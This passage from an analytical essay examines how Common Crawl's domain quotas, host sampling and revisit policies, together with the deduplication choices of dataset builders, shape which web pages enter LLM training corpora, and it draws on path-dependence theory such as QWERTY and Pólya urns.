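| URLs per domain | 35,000,000 | 1,000 | 35,000 |
| URLs per host | 150,000 | 800 | 188 |
| Subdomains per domain | 500,000 | 6 | 83,333 |

The tail consists of domains that rank below 64 million and domains that the crawler has not seen before. Between the top and the tail, the URL limits follow a "log distribution", according to the slides. If that means the limit shrinks by the same factor each time the rank number grows tenfold, the limit would be about 630,000 URLs for the domain ranked 1,000th and about 11,000 for the one ranked millionth. If the cut-off of 64 million still applies, 54 million of the 118 million domains in the July 2026 graph are in the tail.

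The ratio of 35,000 overstates the advantage of most top sites. A site that keeps all its pages on one host can supply at most 150,000 pages, 188 times the tail limit. Other restrictions often limit a site before it reaches its quota. Blogspot.com was the largest domain in Common Crawl's statistics for December 2025, with 19.4 million pages, or 0.9% of the crawl. Wikipedia was second with 4.3 million, and YouTube supplied only 274,000. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains "tend to be underrepresented" because the crawler obeys robots.txt and tries not to overload servers.

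A larger quota also does little to raise a domain's own rank, because the extra pages add outbound links, not inbound ones. Those links benefit the sites they point to, and the domain itself gains only if those sites or their neighbours link back. The quota therefore affects the feedback loop between crawling and ranking mostly through a domain's neighbours.

### Many small blogs on one domain

Blogging platforms are a hard case for domain quotas because thousands of unrelated writers share one registered domain. In 2021, blogspot.com had more than 5 million subdomains, about ten times as many as the top limit allows. If 500,000 blogs shared 35 million URLs equally, each would get 70.

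A blog on its own new domain starts in the tail, where quotas are lowest, but its host can supply up to 800 pages. For someone with several hundred posts, that might allow more pages than a blogging platform's quota would if it were split equally among its blogs, even though the platform's quota is one of the highest. However, the platform's high rank makes its blogs easier for the crawler to find and raises their pages' scores. A popular blog on the platform can also take far more than an equal share, up to the limit of 150,000 pages per host.

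The December 2025 figures show how much the crawler actually took from several platforms:

| Domain | Pages | Hosts | Pages per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| blogspot.com | 19,366,654 | 243,824 | 79 |
| github.io | 292,857 | 26,018 | 11 |
| substack.com | 266,305 | 41,284 | 6 |
| weebly.com | 304,279 | 72,113 | 4 |
| wixsite.com | 282,467 | 84,530 | 3 |

None of these domains reached the 2022 limits for top domains, though some may have had lower limits. Many Wix and Weebly sites probably have only a few pages, so the low averages do not prove that a quota limited how much of them was crawled.

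In 2021, wordpress.com had 5.9 million known subdomains, even more than blogspot.com, and a higher rank (18th). Yet it is missing from the list of domains that supplied more than 94,000 pages in December 2025. Its rank should have given it a large quota, so it is more likely missing because the platform blocks the crawler or slows it down. The millions of writers who share the domain depend on one company's decision about crawlers.

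Small platforms fare worst under the quotas. A regional company might host 10,000 blogs in a language with few speakers and have hardly any links from outside sites. In the tail, all 10,000 blogs together would get six subdomains and 1,000 URLs. If each blogger had published the same texts on their own domain, each could have had nearly 1,000 URLs.

### Whether central hosts have better pages

One argument for taking more pages from central sites is that their pages are better. Ostendorff (2026) tested this at Common Crawl in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*. The study took a random 0.25% of the files in the crawl of February and March 2024 and kept hosts with at least three pages in the sample, which left 3.01 million pages on 532,628 hosts. Ten classifiers then scored every page. Six estimate how useful a page would be for training, and four measure how well it fits a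 topic such as science or medicine.

Ostendorff first measured how much of the variation in scores lies between hosts and how much within them:

ICC = between-host variance / (between-host variance + within-host variance)

A value of 1 would mean that all pages on a host have the same score, and 0 would mean that knowing a page's host does not help predict its score. The ten classifiers gave values from 0.43 to 0.62, so about half of the variation in scores is between hosts. Deciding how much to crawl host by host, as quotas roughly do, therefore makes sense if the crawler can tell which hosts are good.

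Centrality turned out to be a poor predictor of a host's share of high-quality pages. In a simulation, a crawler worked through the hosts in a set order and could fetch only 10% of the pages. When it started with the most central hosts, it collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as in random order, depending on the classifier. With an ideal order, which requires knowing each host's share of good pages in advance, it collected 4.0 to 8.0 times as many. Orders based on PageRank and on Common Crawl's current allocation also fell far short of the ideal. Craw4LLM, an earlier simulation study, had likewise found link counts to be a poor guide.

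Crawling in order of centrality also reached fewer top-level domains, the endings of web addresses such as .com or .vn. It reached 223, compared with 422 in random order. Many endings do not belong to a country, so the number of countries reached did not necessarily fall by half. The simulated crawler also fetched each host in full before moving to the next, whereas Common Crawl's quotas make it move on sooner. The drop is therefore a reason for caution about ranking by centrality without quotas, and it supports having them.

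Language explains part of the weak result. DCLM, one of the ten classifiers, gives non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005. Within each group, more central hosts score slightly higher, with correlations of +0.064 for English hosts and +0.017 for non-English hosts. When Ostendorff pooled the groups, the correlation became negative (−0.083), so the non-English hosts, which DCLM scores higher, must tend to be less central.

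A quality classifier from Nemotron-CC leans the opposite way and scores English hosts higher, with a median of 0.49 compared with 0.37 for other hosts. The correlation between its scores and centrality is higher for all hosts together than for either group alone, which again suggests that English hosts are more central. If so, quotas based on centrality would allow fewer pages from non-English sites, regardless of the quality of those pages. However, all these correlations are small, and the study calculated centrality for hosts, while Common Crawl sets quotas by domain.

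### The pages that the crawler left behind

Ostendorff used Common Crawl's Host Index to see how the real crawl compares. The dataset has one row for every known host in each crawl (*Introducing the Host Index*, 2025). Coverage is the share of a host's known URLs that the crawler has fetched. Ostendorff measured quality as the share of a host's fetched pages that pass GneissWeb, an IBM filter.

The correlation between coverage and quality was −0.08 across 5.65 million hosts, and it ranged from −0.057 to −0.151 in six crawls from 2021 to 2024. The median share of good pages was 20% on the least-covered hosts and 4% on hosts the crawler had covered almost fully. Ostendorff does not consider this a defect, because Common Crawl was not built to collect training data.

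The study then estimated how many good pages the crawler had found but not fetched. For a host with 10,000 known URLs, if 300 of the 1,000 fetched pages pass the filter, an estimated 2,700 of the other 9,000 are good. Across all hosts, the estimate for the early 2024 crawl is 58 million good pages, or about 58 billion tokens. Half of these pages are on hosts with coverage below 20%, and 62% are on 369,534 hosts, 6.5% of the total. Ostendorff calls these 369,534 hosts "hidden gems" because their coverage is below the median while their share of good pages is in the top tenth.

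Addresses ending in .uk account for 23% of the missed pages but only 6.1% of the hosts, and their median coverage is 34%. News sites and scholarly repositories dominate among the hosts that a keyword classifier could label, but it left about 80% of the total unlabelled.

A link-based quota is unlikely to neglect British newspapers and university repositories, so their coverage is probably low because they have more pages than the crawler will take from one host. If so, these losses come from capping large sites, not from taking too little from marginal ones. But the method relies on GneissWeb's filter, whose classifiers learned from English examples, so it is unlikely to reveal good pages that the crawler missed in other languages.

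The figure of 58 million also depends on the unfetched pages being as good as the fetched ones. The crawler takes URLs from the top of a sorted list, so the remaining pages may well be worse, and some of their URLs may no longer work. Ostendorff extrapolates to roughly 6 trillion tokens across more than 100 crawls but cautions that this does not account for repeated pages. The total could be much smaller, because successive crawls may have missed many of the same pages.

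### Which sites the quotas limit

On most of the 5.65 million hosts, the crawler had already fetched nearly every URL it had found, which is a serious objection to blaming quotas for what is missing from training data. A limit of 1,000 URLs doesn't affect a blog with 60 posts, however few sites link to it. For small sites, whether the crawler finds them at all matters more than the quota.

The coverage figures may understate the effect of quotas, because they count only URLs in the crawler's database. Common Crawl explained in July 2026 that measuring its coverage of a whole site would also require counting the pages it has never seen, using either an accurate sitemap or a statistical estimate. According to Nagel's slides, the quota governs how many URLs the crawler samples as well as how many it fetches. A site in the tail might therefore have 5,000 pages, of which only 800 ever enter the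 database, and it would appear fully covered once the crawler had fetched those 800.

The comparison also omits hosts with no fetched pages, because Ostendorff could not calculate their quality. These include any blog that did not get one of its platform's subdomain places. The 5.65 million hosts compared are about an eighth of the 45.2 million in the November 2025 crawl.

The quotas are most likely to limit large sites with few links pointing to them, such as a regional newspaper with 20,000 articles or a long-running forum in a minority language. If the newspaper ranked in the tail, it could supply at most 800 pages from one host in each crawl, while a top-ranking newspaper of the same size could supply all 20,000. Quotas on sites like these could most plausibly cause differences in links to affect which perspectives are collected, but none of these studies counts such sites.

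### Sampling a host before crawling it deeply

Ostendorff proposes replacing centrality with a small test called sample-then-deepen. The crawler fetches three pages from every host, scores them with a classifier, and uses the rest of its budget on the hosts whose samples scored highest.

An invented example shows why this could work. A crawler can fetch 800 pages in total from 100 hosts, each of which has 50 pages. On ten of the hosts, 60% of pages are good, and on the other ninety, 5% are. Taking eight pages from every host yields 84 good pages, 48 from the ten better hosts and 36 from the others. If the crawler instead starts by sampling three pages from each host, it uses 300 fetches and gets about 32 good pages. If the samples correctly identify the ten better hosts, the crawler can then fetch their remaining 470 pages, which include 282 good ones. The last 30 fetches, from the other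 hosts, bring the total to about 315.

A small sample of pages predicts the quality of a host's remaining pages imperfectly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.53 with three sampled pages and 0.57 with five, and it levelled off at around 15 to 20 pages. Even so, in simulations on the crawled pages, sample-then-deepen collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth, though this advantage fell to 1.7 times with larger budgets. Crawling the most central hosts in full was hardly better than equal-depth crawling.

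These simulations used pages that Common Crawl had already selected, so they do not show that three pages are enough for any host on the web. They also left out link discovery. A host with poor pages may link to good ones elsewhere, and a crawler that leaves it after three pages could miss those links. Ostendorff did not run a live crawl or train a model on the results.

A more basic problem is that "quality" in this study means a classifier's score, which depends on the classifier used. Across 462,494 pages, scores from DCLM and the Nemotron quality classifier had a correlation of −0.459, so pages that score well on one tend to score badly on the other. A crawler guided by DCLM would go deep into different hosts than one guided by Nemotron, and would probably collect a different mix of languages.

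Ostendorff warns that giving more budget to high-scoring hosts may reduce the share of languages, regions and types of content that the classifiers score poorly. The study suggests monitoring the mix of languages and reserving part of the budget for broader exploration, but did not test either measure.

Sampling could also create a new form of path dependence. If the crawler kept its first assessment of a host, an unrepresentative sample of three pages could keep that host at minimal depth for years. Drawing a new sample in each crawl could correct the error but would require three more fetches per host.

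## Revisit policy: how often a page is captured again

Quotas limit how many of a site's pages enter one crawl. The revisit policy sets when a crawler fetches a known page again, which affects how many crawls include that page. Revisiting a page can capture changed text, but it uses a fetch that could have gone to a page the crawler has never seen.

If a crawler can fetch 100 pages a month and revisits each of the 600 pages it already knows twice a year, revisits take all 100 fetches and it cannot fetch any new pages. If 400 of the known pages never change and the crawler revisits those only once a year, revisits take about 67 fetches a month, leaving about 33 for new pages. Early search engines had trouble both finding new pages and keeping up with known ones. *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness* (Cho and Garcia-Molina, 2000) cites a study in which new pages took up to six months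 to appear in popular search engines, and up to 14% of the links in those engines no longer worked.

### The freshness formula

Cho and Garcia-Molina define freshness as the share of stored pages that match their live versions. If 15 of 20 copies are current, freshness is 0.75. They assume that each page changes at random moments but at a steady average rate. This assumption fitted their data well when they crawled about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999, although daily visits could not record every change to the pages that changed most often.

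A page changes r times per period on average, and the crawler visits it f times per period at even intervals. At a time t after a visit, the copy is still current with probability e^(−rt). The average of this probability over the gap between two visits, which is 1/f long, is the page's freshness:

F(r, f) = (f/r)(1 − e^(−r/f))

If a page changes once a day on average and the crawler visits it once a day, its freshness is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63.

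When visits are scarce, the formula can give a higher average freshness for visiting pages equally often than for visiting them in proportion to how often they change. Suppose one page changes nine times a day, another changes once a day, and the crawler can make two visits a day in total. With one visit each, the fast page's freshness is 0.11 and the slow page's is 0.63, for a mean of 0.37. With visits in proportion to change, the fast page gets 1.8 visits a day and the slow page gets 0.2. Both pages then change five times per visit, so each has a freshness of 0.20, and the mean is also 0.20.

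| Policy | Visits to the fast page | Visits to the slow page | Mean freshness | New versions captured per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal visits | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1.63 |
| In proportion to change | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.99 |
| Slow page only | 0 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.79 |

A new copy of the fast page goes out of date after less than three hours on average, so visiting it achieves little. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that, for any mix of change rates, visiting all pages equally often works better than visiting them in proportion to how often they change, though the best policy is usually neither. For five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, with five visits a day to share, they calculated that the crawler should ignore the fastest-changing page and visit the others 1.15, 1.36, 1.35 and 1.14 times a day, respectively.

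That calculation treats all pages as equally important. Later models also include how often users request each page, as *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) explains. If a crawler gives more weight to the freshness of pages that many people request, it makes extra visits to popular pages but none to pages that nobody has found yet.

Outdated copies are a problem for a search engine but not for a training-data archive such as Common Crawl, which keeps its old snapshots. A return visit is useful to such an archive if it adds text that the archive lacks. A visit finds a change with probability 1 − e^(−r/f), so f visits capture f(1 − e^(−r/f)) new versions. By this count, visiting pages in proportion to how often they change is the best possible policy, and visiting only slow-changing pages is the worst of the three in the table. This is a reason for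 crawlers that gather training text to revisit the fast-changing pages that a policy designed for freshness would abandon. The count overstates how much new text those pages provide, though, because a "new version" may differ from the last one only in a date or an advertisement.

### How often Common Crawl returns

Common Crawl wants its archive to cover more of the web over time while providing "fresh and frequent snapshots of popular pages". Its revisit rule reflects both aims. The crawler waits longer before returning to a page with a low score, and the wait grows if the next fetch finds the page unchanged.

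Common Crawl has not published the lengths of these waits, so the ones in this example are invented. A high-scoring page starts with a wait of one month and a low-scoring page with a wait of four months. If the waits stayed fixed, the crawler would capture the first page 37 times in three years and the second 10 times. If each wait doubled whenever the page was unchanged, and neither page ever changed, the crawler would capture the first six times and the second four times. Lengthening the waits would remove most of the high-scoring page's advantage. If the high-scoring page changed before every visit, the crawler would still capture it 37 times.

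Figures for Common Crawl's own website show the effect of these waits. At the end of a test dataset, the number of pages the crawler had fetched and classed as fresh enough to skip was rising steadily, while each crawl fetched far fewer.

In mid-2023 Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack that around 50% of each month's URLs had already been included in earlier crawls. Baack attributes this partly to harmonic centrality, since some top domains, such as Wikipedia, always score high. According to Common Crawl's announcements for its eight crawls from April to November 2026, about 5.3 billion of 17.3 billion captures were of new URLs, so the share already in the archive had risen to 69%. The monthly share varied. It was 77% in June (*June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026), 62% in October (*October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026) and 65% in November (*November 2026 Crawl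 Archive Now Available*, 2026).

The rise since 2023 may not be a trend. By the same calculation, known URLs made up 65% of captures in Common Crawl's December 2019 crawl, 47% in late 2020 and 68% in summer 2021. A URL counts as known if it appeared in any earlier crawl, so a page last fetched six years ago counts the same as one fetched last month.

A crawler that revisits a URL may find different text there. Common Crawl compares pairs of crawls by their URLs and by digests, short codes calculated from each page's content. In its statistics up to November 2024, the overlap in digests is small, close to the 1% error of the estimate. This can overstate how often revisits find something new, because a digest changes if any part of the page does, and many pages contain a date or a code that differs on every visit.

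Developers who compare only the extracted text find far more repetition. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that Common Crawl had revisited URLs across snapshots "despite no change in content". *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open language model and its training data, describes removing identical documents first within each of 104 snapshots and then across all of them. The second step removed 43% of the remaining documents. Some of these were copies on other websites, but many must have been repeated captures of the same page.

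### When repeated captures become training weight

The number of copies of a page depends on how long it stays online and how often the crawler captures it. In the model that Paris and colleagues use, the operator can change only how often the page is captured, partly through the revisit policy. If a page outside the persistent core (the sites that every crawl captures) stays online for 40 monthly crawls, capturing it in half of them produces 20 copies, and capturing it in a tenth produces four.

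Deduplication, the removal of identical or very similar documents, affects how many of the 20 copies can enter the training corpus. All 20 can if developers deduplicate each snapshot separately, but only one can if they deduplicate across all snapshots.

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tried both approaches on English text from 96 snapshots, about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. They used MinHash, which finds documents that share many short word sequences, and set it to catch documents that were at least 75% similar. To deduplicate across snapshots, they worked backwards from the newest, removing from each snapshot whatever matched a newer one. This deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens overall. A model trained on a sample of the result scored little better than one trained on text with all its duplicates.

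To find out why, the researchers trained two models on text from one of the older snapshots, from late 2013. The first model used the 31 billion tokens that had survived deduplication. The second used text that deduplication had deleted because it also appeared in later snapshots, once the researchers had removed duplicates within that text. The model trained on the deleted text did better. In the samples the researchers read, the surviving text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

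Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately, the method FineWeb uses. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on them matched one trained on RefinedWeb. They suspect that deduplication helps mostly by removing copies from groups of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that it can do harm in groups smaller than about 100. A page captured once in each of 20 snapshots forms one of these small groups, and FineWeb keeps all 20 copies.

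The researchers also tried keeping only one copy per URL, which removed 71.5% of the tokens, so the average URL had supplied about three and a half times as much text as a single capture would. None of their lighter methods for deduplicating across snapshots beat deduplicating each snapshot separately.

These results are good evidence that pages that reappear in later crawls are, on average, more useful for training than pages that do not. They do not show that each extra copy is useful, because the 2013 experiment compared different pages rather than different numbers of copies of the same page. Usefulness here means scores on eight English benchmarks of knowledge and common-sense reasoning. Whether a 2013 page reappeared also depended on Common Crawl, since a page that stayed online but was never fetched again would be in the group that looked less useful.

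### Corpora that repeat documents on purpose

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, separated removing duplicates from deciding how often to repeat each document. Their dataset covers more than 1,000 languages other than English. They removed duplicates across almost 100 snapshots, one language at a time, and recorded how many copies each remaining document had. They then repeated some documents, a step they call rehydration. The number of repeats depends on how many copies a document had and how often their quality filters rejected documents with that many copies. Documents with a single copy and those with the most copies tended to be of lower quality, so the extra weight goes mainly to documents in between.

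The team tested the method by training separate models for nine languages, including Arabic, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Deduplication alone helped some languages much more than others, and the benefit had no clear link to how much text a language had. Rehydration improved scores even where deduplication had helped little. Under rehydration, a page that Common Crawl has captured many times can still get extra weight, but only if documents with similar numbers of copies pass the filters unusually often.

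Other recent developers treat duplicates differently. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, counts a document three times if it had 2 to 5 copies, five times if it had up to 100, eight times if it had up to 1,000, and ten times beyond that. Its developers chose these weights by judgement and small experiments, because they consider duplication only an indirect sign of quality. Documents with more than one copy make up about 65% of the English web text in the training mix. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, keeps one copy of each document and stores a weight that users can choose to apply. The weight is proportional to the number of copies, with a cap for very large groups that are probably spam.

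Olmo 3's developers removed far more, using deduplication to reduce their collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. They later repeated documents according to quality scores instead of copy counts.

The table compares two pages that never change, one that Common Crawl captured 20 times and one that it captured twice.

| Corpus | Copies from different snapshots | Weight of the first page relative to the second |
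|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | All kept | 10 |
| *Fine PT-PT Web* | One kept, with an optional weight in proportion to copies | 10, if users apply the weight |
| *K2-V2* | One kept, then repeated in fixed bands | 1.7 |
| FineWeb2 | One kept, then repeated by copy count and filter results | Varies by language |
| *Olmo 3* | One kept, then repeated by quality | 1, before the quality step |

*InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (2024), a collection of mathematical web pages, compromises between these rules by keeping only the newest copy of each URL from each year's snapshots. A page could still count once for every year in which the crawler captured it.

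The number of copies of a text is a poor measure of how often a crawler revisited a page. *LLM360 K2* (2025) lists three sources of duplicates: standard text that appears on millions of pages, good articles that other sites repost, and pages that Common Crawl fetched more than once. Reposting reflects other people's choices, whereas a repeat fetch may result only from a high link score. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) separates reposts from repeat fetches by recording how many domains carry a document and how many snapshots it appears in, and treats the snapshot count as a sign of longevity. Its developers use both counts as one quality signal among several so that frequency does not "covertly steer dataset composition".

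*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) counts how many different corpora contain a document. It treats each corpus's filtering as an independent assessment of quality, so it considers a document that several corpora include to be probably good. The filters may be independent, but many of these corpora draw on Common Crawl. A page that the crawler captured in 20 snapshots has more chances to enter each of those corpora than a page it captured once, and a page it never fetched has none.

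Even deduplication across all snapshots removes only repeated text. If a newspaper's front page carries different stories at each of 20 captures, MinHash finds no match and all 20 versions stay, but a local-history page unchanged since 2014 is kept only once, however often the crawler returns. Revisits can therefore give more weight in any of these corpora to sites that publish continually. Much of the added text is new writing, which a developer would want, and in that case the site gains from publishing more as well as from its rank.

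### Static pages that outlive their sites

Old snapshots partly offset the disadvantage that long revisit waits seem to create for small sites with static pages. Common Crawl eventually removes a dead site's URLs from its database, but the snapshots remain available. A village history society might put 30 pages online in 2014, attract few links, and close its site in 2018. If the crawler captured each page twice before then, anyone who builds a corpus from all the snapshots can still use the text.

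Revisit policy affects many pages because web addresses often disappear. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) used 15 half-yearly crawls of German university websites, made between 2013 and 2021, to estimate how quickly this happens. About 27% of addresses disappeared each year. At that rate, only a fifth of the original addresses would remain after five years. Some of the missing pages had probably moved to new addresses. But pages may disappear faster from the website of a village society, which may not have staff to maintain it as universities do.

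How much the society's pages count depends on how the developer builds the corpus. A corpus made from one recent snapshot omits them because the site no longer exists. If the developer deduplicates each snapshot separately, each of the society's pages appears twice, while a static page captured in 20 snapshots appears 20 times. If the developer deduplicates across all snapshots, each page appears once, so the society's pages count as much as those from a surviving site.

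Keeping the newest copy does not disadvantage the society either, because nothing newer replaces its pages. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) kept the most recent of any matching pages, and fewer than 20% of the pages from around 2020 survived. The surviving pages had no close match in later snapshots. They include pages that had vanished or whose text had changed, pages on sites that have since blocked the crawler, and pages the crawler had not revisited.

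The text that survived deduplication in FineWeb's 2013 experiment consisted of such leftovers, and it was worse than the text that was removed. A history society's pages would have been mixed in with advertisements and keyword lists. FineWeb2 found that single-copy documents are of lower quality on average. This puts the society's pages at a further disadvantage, because rehydration gives documents extra weight according to copy count and cannot distinguish a page captured once because it was spam from one captured once because few sites linked to it.

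A static page needs only one capture to enter the archive, and later visits mainly affect its weight, so the first visit matters much more than the revisit policy for the page's presence in a corpus. Revisits matter more for a small site that keeps publishing. If the crawler returns to its front page only once a year, it may miss the links to new posts, and Baack notes that the monthly crawls do not account for material published between them. The crawler never captures posts that appear and vanish between two visits.

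### Which sites a revisit rule favours

When a crawler uses link scores to decide how soon to capture a page again, it returns sooner to established sites, whether or not they have changed. If developers then keep a copy from every snapshot, a page captured five times as often has five times the weight in a corpus like FineWeb. Scheduling captures by how often pages change, rather than by link score, favours sites that publish often, which may be established newspapers or new blogs.

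New sites benefit when the crawler revisits unchanged pages less often and uses the freed fetches for URLs it has never visited. In the example of 600 known pages, revisiting static pages less often raised the number of free fetches from zero to 33. But Common Crawl's fetch list also ranks new URLs by score, so many of the 33 may go to new articles on well-linked sites.

The gain can also be brief. Once fetched, a new site's pages become known pages with low scores. If they have not changed by the second visit, the crawler may not return for a long time, and until it does, the links it would have found there to other new sites stay out of the web graph.

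## Lock-in or mere persistence: what repeated crawls show

Many of the same sites appear in Common Crawl month after month, either because the crawler happened to reach them early or because any crawler would have found and kept them. Only the first explanation would be path dependence, and it would amount to lock-in only if the early advantage never faded. Economists studied the same problem decades ago when they asked why some technologies come to dominate their markets.

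### How a technology locks in

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) illustrates path dependence with the history of the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error so that its typebars would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s only about 5,000 QWERTY machines existed, and rivals soon offered other layouts. By the mid-1890s better machines no longer needed QWERTY to prevent jams, but manufacturers were settling on it.

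David's explanation is touch typing, which typists first learned on QWERTY machines in the late 1880s. He names three causes of lock-in:

- **Technical interrelatedness:** a keyboard was worth more to an employer if typists already knew its layout.
- **Economies of scale:** every new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive, and every new machine made the layout more worth learning.
- **Quasi-irreversibility:** manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not cheaply retrain.

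Interrelatedness and scale have close counterparts in crawling. A site's rank depends on which other sites the crawler has fetched, and a group of sites with more known links gets more fetches. Irreversibility is weaker, because Common Crawl can add seeds or change its ranking, as it did in 2017, and old URLs drop out of its database. But a better schedule today can't recover a page that vanished before any crawler reached it.

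Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it, and a chance event, such as a dog running into the road, may decide which side wins. In his formal model, half of the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. If both technologies improve with use, a run of buyers who prefer A can put it so far ahead that even those who prefer B choose A. Until then, the lead can reverse.

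Arthur calls a process ergodic if different sequences of small events lead, in all likelihood, to the same market shares. A crawl is ergodic in this sense if the corpora collected from different starting points on the same web become more and more alike.

### Urns with and without fresh balls

David compares the typewriter market to a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so red's share is 2/3.

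Red's expected share now stays at 2/3 however long the drawing continues. The next draw is red with probability 2/3, which raises the share to 3/4, and blue with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 2/4. The average is (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 2/4) = 2/3, and the same holds for every later draw. If the first ball had been blue, red's expected final share would be 1/3. The first draw therefore makes a lasting difference on average, but red still ends up in the minority in a quarter of the runs that begin with a red draw.

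Neither colour takes over completely in this simple urn. David distinguishes it from a generalised version with stronger reinforcement, in which one colour's share approaches 100%. Both outcomes occurred in the invented example of two groups of sites, A and B. A kept its 60% share when the crawler divided its fetches in proportion to links, but A's share rose to 100% when the crawler squared the number of links.

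In another variant, some of the new balls have a random colour, regardless of what the urn contains. The table gives the expected share of red balls after a first red draw.

| Balls in the urn | No fresh balls | 20% of new balls have a random colour | 50% have a random colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 100 | 67% | 58% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 55% | 51% |
| 1,000,000 | 67% | 51% | 50% |

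With any steady supply of fresh balls, red's share approaches one half from either start, so the process is ergodic. Convergence can take a very long time because the urn keeps all its early balls. If each new ball instead replaces a randomly chosen old one, the effect of the start fades much faster. With 20% fresh balls, only about 14% of an early lead remains after the urn has replaced its contents ten times.

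Common Crawl's database is closer to the urn with replacement, since old URLs leave it. But new URLs from sites the crawler already knows don't count as fresh balls. Only URLs that arrive regardless of earlier crawls do, and nobody has published their share.

### Whether lasting means mistaken

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dismissed the QWERTY story as a myth. A standard can last because replacing it would cost more than it would gain, in which case keeping it is not a mistake. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) likewise found that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as AZERTY, were efficient adaptations to their users' needs. David replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than its critics presume.

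The objection reasonably applies to crawlers too. Wikipedia's presence in every snapshot doesn't show that anything has gone wrong, and a corpus that left it out for variety would be worse. But the objection is about efficiency, and a crawl's history could affect whose perspectives a corpus contains without making the corpus less efficient. Crawls with different starting points might lead to two corpora that produce equally capable models, one with more text from Indian newspapers and the other with more from Australian ones. Benchmark scores would give no reason to prefer either corpus, and which one was built would depend on the accident of where the crawl started.

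### An earlier dispute about search engines

Twenty years ago, computer scientists disagreed about whether search engines had created a loop in which popular pages rank first, so more people see them and link to them, which raises their rank again.

Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared how many links pointed to each of 7.8 million pages. The 20% of pages that started with the most links gained more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none.

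These figures show that popular pages gained more links, but not that search engines were the reason. Pages that people link to for their quality would gain more links even if nobody used search. Pages between the 60th and 80th percentiles also gained proportionally more links than the most popular pages. In terms of the urn model, reinforcement was weaker than proportional near the top, and pages at the bottom gained hardly any links.

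To isolate the effect of search, Cho and Roy compared two theoretical models. In one, people find new pages only by following links, and in the other only through a search engine. A new page took 60 times longer to become popular in the search model. This often-repeated figure follows from the models' assumptions, but real users both search and browse.

Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006), in *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, tested the predicted relation between links and traffic. They assumed that traffic to a site is proportional to k^γ, where k is the number of links to it. If people only followed links, γ would be 1, and a site with ten times the links would get ten times the visitors. If people only used search, the researchers calculated that γ would be about 1.8, and the same site would get about 63 times the visitors. In data on 28,164 sites, traffic rose more slowly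 with links than even the link-following model predicted.

They attribute this to how specific most queries are. A search for a rare plant returns few pages, so a small botanical site can come first without competing against the most popular sites. When the researchers added a realistic spread of queries to their model, it matched the data. The study measured traffic at one time and did not follow how sites gained links, so it weakens the case for a vicious circle without ruling it out. Position in the results still matters a great deal. In *You are how (and where) you search?*, a study of browsing records from Germany and Switzerland, the top five results received around 90% of clicks.

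Specific queries helped small sites in this account, but a crawler answers no queries. Common Crawl ranks all domains in a single list, where the botanical site competes with every other domain. It therefore has to rely on quotas and random sampling to give small sites the chance that specific queries give them in a search engine. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues similarly proposed adding some randomness to search rankings, because popularity is a poor guide to the quality of new pages.

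The dispute also showed that the distribution of popularity reveals little about its cause. According to *Characterizing and modeling the dynamics of online popularity*, rich-get-richer models can explain why a few pages have most of the links and traffic, but it is hard to confirm that popularity actually develops that way. Common Crawl's snapshots can help test this because they record many years of change.

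### Estimating coverage from overlap

*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* introduced a way of reading those changes. It uses an urn that holds every URL a crawler could fetch. Over a year, a share α of the URLs survives, and new ones replace the rest. Each crawl takes a random share c, its coverage. The share of one crawl's URLs that reappear in a crawl t years later, known as containment, is then

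g(t) = c × α^t

For the German Academic Web, an archive of German university websites, the estimated coverage was 0.46 and the estimated yearly survival was 0.73. A URL in one crawl therefore had about a 34% chance (0.46 × 0.73) of appearing in a crawl one year later. The formula fitted the 15 crawls well.

But the method relies on each crawl drawing pages at random, which doesn't happen under lock-in. Suppose a website has 100 pages that never change and a crawler fetches the same 50 every time. All 50 reappear in each crawl, so the formula gives a coverage of 100% when the true coverage is 50%.

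The study tries to detect such habits with a "crawler bias coefficient", the observed overlap between two crawls divided by the overlap the formula predicts. A value above 1 means the crawler returned to the same parts of the web more than chance would explain. However, the researchers calculate the coefficient from deviations around their fitted curve. If the crawler is equally repetitive in every pair of crawls, the repetition raises the fitted estimate of coverage instead, and the coefficient stays near 1.

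### A persistent core and a changing shell

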